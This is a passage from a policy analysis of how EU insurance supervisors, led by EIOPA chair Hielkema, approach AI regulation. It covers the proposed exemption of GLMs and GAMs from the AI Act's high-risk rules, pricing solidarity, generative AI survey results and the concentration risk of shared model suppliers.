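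The proposed exception depends on the form of the model, not on how the insurer arrived at it. As worded, it would probably cover the GLM for which software picked 20 of 300 characteristics, provided someone supervised it. That goes further than the usual argument for GLMs, which rests on experts choosing the characteristics themselves.

Hielkema sent the letter late, less than four weeks before Parliament and Council negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May. The Commission's draft guidelines followed on 19 May, and their insurance pages do not mention GLMs. The Parliament adopted the negotiated text on 16 June.

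Two days after that vote, Hielkema made the case again in *Keynote speech for AAE's European conference of actuaries* (2026). She argued that GLMs and GAMs often have stable parameters, that firms and supervisors understand their risks well, and that treating them like black-box AI would add burden "without improving protection". She also said firms should not have to explain the same model to several authorities with overlapping responsibilities. On 10 July, EIOPA sent the Commission a letter and technical annex (2026) asking it to exclude GLMs and GAMs from the high-risk category. EIOPA described the annex as "further input".

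The final Omnibus includes neither amendment. Point 5(c) is unchanged, and the revised article on guidelines gives the three financial authorities no role. The Omnibus keeps the original Act's requirement that national AI authorities consult the relevant sector's authorities, "as appropriate", before giving guidance in that sector. That may help national insurance supervisors, but not EIOPA. The lawmakers reduced overlap between the AI Act and product safety laws, including those on machinery, but did not do the same for insurers.

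The guidelines were still a draft when the Omnibus was published in late July, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The Commission could use the final version to say that ordinary GLMs and GAMs are not AI systems. It would struggle to use the guidelines to exempt a model that does meet the definition of an AI system, because point 5(c) contains no such exception. To exempt such a model, it would need a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and would have to show that the use no longer poses significant risks and that the change does not lower the overall level of protection.

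Other organisations supported EIOPA. According to the German Association of Actuaries, the German insurers' association GDV wanted the definition clarified, Germany's supervisor BaFin favoured a narrower one, and the European Central Bank made a similar argument for financial services. In July the AAE (2026) went further than EIOPA by asking the Commission to exclude mortality tables and Cox models, which estimate how characteristics affect death rates over time, and to classify systems by their autonomy instead of the type of insurance.

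### Does the case for exempting GLMs and GAMs hold up?

EIOPA and the actuaries rely on three premises: the models are transparent, they are not autonomous, and existing supervision covers them.

Transparency is the easiest to defend. The German Association of Actuaries gives an invented example of a motor insurance model in which each extra year of age lowers expected claim frequency by about 2.5%, and each step up in regional class raises it by about 20%. You can read both effects directly from the model's weights. The association contrasts this with a neural network whose predictions rise and fall irregularly with age. Because the association made up the data, the comparison illustrates the difference but doesn't measure how large it usually is.

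Real GLMs can be harder to read. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, notes in its *Annexe 2* that the link function can reduce transparency somewhat. In a logistic regression, for example, a characteristic that doubles the odds of a claim raises a 1% probability to about 2%, but a 50% probability to 67%. A model with hundreds of interacting terms is also much less transparent than the €360 example. Even so, an actuary can trace any price back to its parts, which is an advantage over boosted trees.

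The **autonomy** criterion is harder to apply. EIOPA told the EU institutions that GLMs, in use since the 1980s, are not autonomous, according to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026). The German actuaries accept that GLMs often run unattended, but distinguish this from AI autonomy because experts have fixed the equation and it doesn't change until they update it. Boosted trees that an insurer retrains once a year also don't change between updates. The two kinds of model differ in whether experts decided the structure, and by that test a GLM with automated selection may count as autonomous.

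Existing supervision covers these models, and the reliefs show that lawmakers took this into account. But the reliefs also weaken the complaint that the Act duplicates existing rules, as does the decision to have the financial supervisor enforce it. The remaining duties, such as the fundamental rights assessment, have no close match in Solvency II or the IDD. The AAE says that existing rules already manage consumer risks well and that high-risk duties would not materially reduce those risks, but its statement gives no figures on unfair pricing to support this.

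Even if all three premises were true, a transparent model could still treat people unfairly. For example, a life insurer's GLM might multiply premiums by 1.3 in certain postcodes where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. The multiplier would be visible to everyone, but someone would still have to check whether it reflects mortality or gaps in the data, and the AI Act would require that check. Hielkema concedes that "pricing models can still create unfair outcomes", but argues that regulation should match the risk of the tool.

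Recital 58 of the Act bases point 5(c) on how a system is used, citing people's livelihoods, financial exclusion and discrimination. A simple formula can affect all of these as much as a complicated one. Recital 37 of the Omnibus gives EIOPA some support, because it says the high-risk requirements address risks inherent to AI, including unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency, but the first risk it lists is bias, which a simple formula can also produce.

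The German actuaries also warn that applying the same rules to simple and complex models would give insurers less reason to choose simple ones. That is plausible, but some of the incentive would remain because a GLM would still be easier to document and explain under the high-risk rules.

How much protection customers would lose depends on which exclusion EIOPA gets. If a GLM remained an AI system but stopped being high-risk, the insurer would no longer have to carry out the fundamental rights assessment or give applicants the notice. EIOPA's opinion would then apply, including its expectations on fairness and data. If GLMs fell outside the definition of an AI system, the opinion's detailed controls would not apply either, leaving only data protection law, equality law and the general insurance-law duty to control mathematical models.

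Excluding GLMs from the definition of an AI system could make bias harder to find. The Omnibus allows companies, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias in AI systems, including those that are not high-risk. An insurer whose GLM was not an AI system would need another legal basis for using such data to check whether its postcodes introduce bias.

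## Hielkema's case for AI supervision and the evidence behind it

The attempt to exempt GLMs and GAMs fits into a wider argument that Hielkema has made in speeches and articles since September 2025. She wants insurers to use AI, believes that existing laws can mostly control it, and wants supervisors to get better at applying them. A 2025 survey of insurers supports some of her argument, especially about outside suppliers. It provides almost no evidence on what is probably her most serious worry, that finer pricing will leave some people unable to afford cover.

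### Existing rules and public trust

In *Supervision of AI*, a video speech to a conference in Singapore six weeks after the opinion came out, Hielkema (2025) said that even before the AI Act, insurers' use of AI "did not take place in an unregulated space". Solvency II and the IDD applied whatever technology an insurer chose, so EIOPA's job was to explain the existing duties. She repeated this the following March in an article for the magazine of Eurofi, a financial policy forum. In EIOPA's *Insurance, innovation and investment* (2026), she wrote that the challenge was "not to create entirely new rules" but to apply existing principles consistently.

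This shows that rules apply to AI, but it is harder to show that they are good enough. EIOPA's review of the Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD) found gaps in how it handles digital sales. Lehtmets notes that people used to see the directive's technological neutrality as a strength, but thinks the gaps are getting harder to ignore.

Others thought the guidance lacked detail. In its reply to the draft opinion, the Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) asked how it would apply to personal insurance as opposed to commercial cover or reinsurance. It also asked for guidance on generative AI in fraud detection, where fabricated content creates new problems. Hielkema answered in September that EIOPA would analyse specific AI systems in more detail and provide guidance "where appropriate".

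She also cites a July 2025 application paper from the IAIS as international support. It explains how to apply the IAIS's global standards, the Insurance Core Principles, when supervising AI. Hielkema says the IAIS had first concluded that the principles needed no change but that supervisors needed practical guidance. The paper covers data governance, explainability and human oversight, and applies them to particular uses in insurance. In one example, a supervisor should spend more time on a system that determines claim payouts than on one that retrieves documents, and should expect the insurer to control the payout system more tightly. This advice on supervisors' own resources is a useful addition to EIOPA's opinion, which is mostly about the insurer's controls.

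The IAIS paper is weaker support for EIOPA's position than it looks. Hielkema helps lead the IAIS and heads its FinTech Forum, so the two bodies did not reach their views independently. General principles are also easier to apply to new technology than a directive that requires people who sell insurance to have a good reputation.

Her case for having rules at all rests on trust. She told the Singapore audience that unrestricted innovation could erode it, and cited a Eurobarometer survey in which 24% of EU consumers did not trust insurers to collect and use their personal data ethically. That result concerns data use rather than AI, and it doesn't show whether stricter supervision would increase trust. Her example of bias is more persuasive. If developers train a system on data that reflects decades of unequal treatment of women, it can repeat that treatment on a much larger scale.

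Eurofi's *Leveraging the role of insurance in the EU economy* (2026) summarises a March seminar at which an unnamed national supervisor took a similar view, supporting innovation only where it protects consumers "through fair pricing and real oversight".

### Risk pooling and the driver who works shifts

Hielkema made her most concrete argument about pricing in Vienna on 15 April 2026. Some motor insurers use telematics to record how, when and where a customer drives, and set the premium accordingly. In *Supervising innovation in insurance*, Hielkema (2026) said that a system that rewards a careful young driver can also "price out" someone who regularly drives late at night because of shift work. She worried that insurance could become highly accurate actuarially while people contributed less to supporting one another.

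Suppose, as an invented example, that an insurer covers 1,000 drivers, 100 of whom work night shifts. Expected claims are €400 a year for each day driver and €700 for each night driver. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it charges everyone the average, €430 before costs. Once it tracks driving times, it can charge day drivers €400 and night drivers €700, so each day driver pays €30 less and each night driver pays €270 more.

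Finer pricing still leaves some pooling, since a day driver who pays €400 and causes a €50,000 crash relies on everyone else's premiums. It removes the transfer from people with low expected claims to people with high ones. Hielkema uses the word "solidarity" without separating the two, but her worry is about losing the transfer from low-risk to high-risk people.

One insurer alone would also struggle to preserve that transfer. If it keeps charging €430, a competitor can offer the day drivers a price of €400. As they leave, the average cost of insuring those who remain rises towards €700.

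The controls in EIOPA's opinion would do little for the night-shift worker. The insurer could remove every error and bias from its model, document it perfectly, and still charge €700, because night driving is more expensive to insure in this example. To protect that driver, legislators would have to restrict the use of driving times or make insurers share the cost in some other way, and day drivers would then pay more. Hielkema proposed neither in Vienna. Her other example, a driver whose journeys reveal a home in a deprived postcode, is easier for a supervisor to address, because the insurer can test whether the postcode predicts claims or is mainly a proxy for something it is not allowed to use.

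The problem doesn't depend on complicated AI. An actuary could add night mileage to a GLM and get much the same result, because the problem comes from the detail of the data. More detailed data can also help people, as Hielkema has long accepted. In an earlier article for Insurance Europe, *Data as a driver of inclusion in insurance*, she described insurance as "founded on risk pooling" and argued that digital transformation could help close some gaps in cover.

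In her Singapore speech, Hielkema cited EIOPA's Consumer Trends Report, in which national authorities saw benefits from AI pricing, such as lower costs, but worried about higher premiums and reduced access for vulnerable customers. Those concerns are informed, but neither that speech nor her Vienna speech gives figures on how many people have lost cover or how much premiums have diverged.

EIOPA had asked outside experts to look into such questions. In February 2025, it set up a Consultative Expert Group on Data Use in Insurance with 26 members (EIOPA, 2025). About ten worked for insurers and five for universities, while two came from the consumer organisation BEUC and the campaign group Finance Watch. The group was due to finish within 12 months of March 2025. In Vienna, Hielkema promised its report for June 2026, but as of early December, no such report is publicly known.

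A paper on a similar subject, EIOPA's *Impact of digitalisation on risk mutualisation, ethical considerations* (2026), did come out on 10 July. It comes from the Insurance and Reinsurance Stakeholder Group, a standing panel that advises EIOPA, and EIOPA lists it as stakeholder advice. It is therefore not the promised report, which was to cover data use more broadly, and it does not represent EIOPA's own position on risk pooling.

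### What insurers reported about generative AI

Hielkema has better data on how widely insurers use AI. *Scaling AI in insurance* (2025), another article she wrote for Eurofi, draws on a 2024 digitalisation report, which found that half of non-life insurers and just under a quarter of life insurers were using AI of some kind.

In May 2025, EIOPA (2025) launched a survey on generative AI alone, partly to keep the exercise simple. It sent the questions out through national supervisors, let any insurer take part, and set a deadline of 15 July. The results appeared on 2 February 2026 as EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), based on answers from 347 insurers in 25 countries. EIOPA's announcement of the results, DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) and Mitton and Smith (2026), in *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, give these main figures, along with one from Lehtmets:

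| What insurers reported | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already using generative AI | 65% of insurers | DLA Piper |
| Planning to adopt it within three years | 23% of insurers | DLA Piper |
| Uses in internal work | 64% of uses | DLA Piper |
| Uses that deal with customers | 36% of uses | DLA Piper |
| Customer-facing uses still at proof of concept | 75% of those uses | Lehtmets |
| Agentic uses | 84 of 957 uses, including 49 for customers | DLA Piper |
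| Dedicated AI policy | Almost 50% of insurers, almost 70% of generative AI users | Mitton and Smith |

The 65% is not evidence of growth from the 50% in the earlier report, because the two surveys asked about different technology and the later figure combines life and non-life insurers.

Most uses of all kinds were still proofs of concept, which are trials to find out whether an idea works. If the percentages apply to all 957 uses, insurers reported about 345 customer-facing ones and had taken only about 85 of them beyond that stage. In Vienna, Hielkema said that more than a third of *firms* were developing customer-facing applications, but the 36% is a share of uses. One insurer can report several uses, so the share of firms could be quite different.

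The term "agentic AI" needs similar care. Hielkema defines it as systems capable of independent decision-making, but DLA Piper's examples of agentic uses already in production include software that automatically summarises customer calls. A summary can be wrong, but writing one takes far less independent judgement than deciding a claim. Insurers expected agents to spread into claims, underwriting and fraud detection over three to five years.

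Insurers adopted generative AI mainly to improve efficiency and lower costs, according to EIOPA (2026). Concerns about privacy and security, regulatory compliance and a shortage of skilled staff held adoption back. The risk insurers named most often was hallucinations (plausible but false outputs), followed by cybersecurity and data protection. Hielkema gave the example of a customer who asks a chatbot whether a policy covers some damage and is wrongly given a clear, reassuring "yes".

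Almost a third of the insurers using generative AI had no dedicated policy for it. This doesn't necessarily break the law, since a general risk policy may also cover generative AI. But a policy is only a basic measure, and DLA Piper reports that far fewer firms had comprehensive AI governance.

Hielkema called the survey sample representative. That seems fair by premium income, since it covered an estimated 80% of EU gross written premiums, according to iason's *EIOPA Survey on Generative AI Shows Swift But Cautious Adoption* (2026). The claim is more doubtful by number of firms, because EIOPA's risk dashboard of July 2026 draws on data from 2,091 individual insurers, about six times as many as answered the survey. Large companies must be heavily overrepresented, and firms with AI projects to report may have been more likely to reply. The share of all European insurers using generative AI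 in mid-2025 could therefore well have been below 65%.

A bigger problem is that the survey relies on insurers' own answers. Hielkema welcomed the "strong human oversight" in the results, but the questionnaire doesn't show whether the people overseeing these systems catch the systems' mistakes. The firms also had a reason to sound careful, because their own supervisors passed on the questions. EIOPA could learn more about chatbots by asking each one the same coverage questions and comparing the answers with the policy wording. To assess pricing, it would need data on premiums and refusals, which a survey of generative AI doesn't provide.

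### Dependence on outside suppliers

The survey gives stronger support to Hielkema's concern about suppliers. Insurers tended to buy ready-made products for general office work. For core processes, they more often built their own applications on top of third-party or open-source models. DLA Piper reports that 38% used retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model relevant company documents when it answers. Another 21% used fine-tuning, or further training on the company's own data, and 27% did neither. Insurers that use retrieval-augmented generation still depend on whoever supplies the underlying model.

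In Vienna, Hielkema called the management of these suppliers "critical" because a change to one model could affect the whole industry. She developed the point in Brussels on 2 September in her *Keynote speech at the Geneva Association PROGRES-Seminar* (Hielkema, 2026), warning of "correlated errors", where one defective update disrupts pricing or claims at several insurers at once.

If ten insurers use separate claims models, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is about one in ten trillion. If they all depend on one model with the same 5% risk, that chance is 5%. Both cases average half an insurer failure a year, but when a shared model fails, it affects all ten insurers at once. Shared bias is also worse for customers, because someone wrongly turned away by one insurer may be turned away by the others too.

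Insurers told EIOPA that they used DORA, the AI Act and other sectoral rules to deal with this dependence. Mitton and Smith found it slightly strange that the AI Act mattered less to insurers than DORA. But contracts and recovery plans only protect individual companies. An insurer can't know how many of its competitors rely on the same model, so supervisors have to work that out. Hielkema argued in September 2026 that no authority can assess a global technology provider "through a purely domestic lens". A year earlier she had said that every jurisdiction needs access to AI systems developed elsewhere to understand them and assess their risks.

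### Supervisors who use AI themselves

Hielkema told the Vienna audience that supervisors cannot oversee innovation if they are unwilling to change their own practices. She wants them to use AI to spot risks earlier and to automate routine work, which would leave more time for judgement. They also need to understand what insurers show them. In her September 2025 article, she says supervisors need new expertise in subjects including model design, data pipelines and explainability techniques.

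EIOPA offers its members training through the Supervisory Digital Finance Academy, including on generative AI, and holds industry roundtables on the AI Act. In June 2025 it ran a "TechSprint", at which start-ups and mixed teams worked on AI tools for pensions. But Hielkema gave no example of an AI tool that had helped a supervisor find a problem sooner. Her warning about shared models applies to supervisors too. If all 27 national supervisors used the same tool to screen insurers, they could all miss the same failing company.

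### Simpler rules, with the supervisory tools intact

Hielkema has been consistent on simplification. She told the European Parliament on 17 November 2025 that it should not come at the expense of resilience or lead to deregulation, according to Agence Europe's *For Chairpersons of European Supervisory Authorities, competitiveness means simplification, efficiency and collaboration*. In June 2026, she urged the EU to simplify "with a compass, not with an axe". She favours shorter guidelines, less reporting and lighter duties for small, simple insurers. She opposes cuts that leave supervisors short of data, partly because supervisors would then send firms more one-off requests. She also warned that simplifying at EU level achieves little if 27 countries then add their own demands.

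This is her main answer to insurers who find the rules too heavy. She accepts part of their complaint. In September 2025 she wrote that the AI Act "adds a new compliance layer" to insurance law and that coordination was needed to avoid excessive burden, particularly for smaller firms. Insurance Europe worries that the opinion could create new duties in practice, but she says it adds no regulation and leaves firms room to adapt their controls.

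In September 2026 she went further and suggested reconsidering a "more principles- and outcomes-based approach". Supervisors would have more scope to judge how a principle applies to a case, firms would answer for the results, and everyone would accept some uncertainty in advance. This suits a fast-changing technology, but it also gives 27 supervisors more room to disagree, and EIOPA's main task is to prevent such disagreement. Hielkema's remedy is "supervisory unity", with shared standards and some centralisation. But judging firms by outcomes requires agreement on how to measure those outcomes, and EIOPA has left insurers to choose their own test of fairness.

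### How her emphasis has changed

In September 2025 Hielkema presented the AI Act mostly as good news. She told the Singapore conference that its high-risk duties should not be new to insurers, because Solvency II and the IDD had "the same expectations". By the following spring she was campaigning to exempt GLMs and GAMs from those duties. Her earlier statement went too far, because the Act adds duties with no close match in insurance law, such as the fundamental rights assessment. An exemption would therefore spare insurers more than duplicated paperwork.

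Her attention has also moved from the conduct of individual insurers towards failures that spread between them. The Singapore speech dealt mainly with bias, privacy and pricing. A year later in Brussels, she put more weight on shared providers and on AI that strengthens cyberattacks. Between the two speeches, in July 2026, EIOPA (2026) raised its rating of digitalisation and cyber risks to high, citing advances in frontier AI, geopolitical tensions and insurers' exposure through the cyber cover they sell.

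The Brussels speech is her fullest recent public statement on AI. Less than two weeks later she addressed a pensions conference in Dublin, and the later speeches on EIOPA's list are about pensions and savings.
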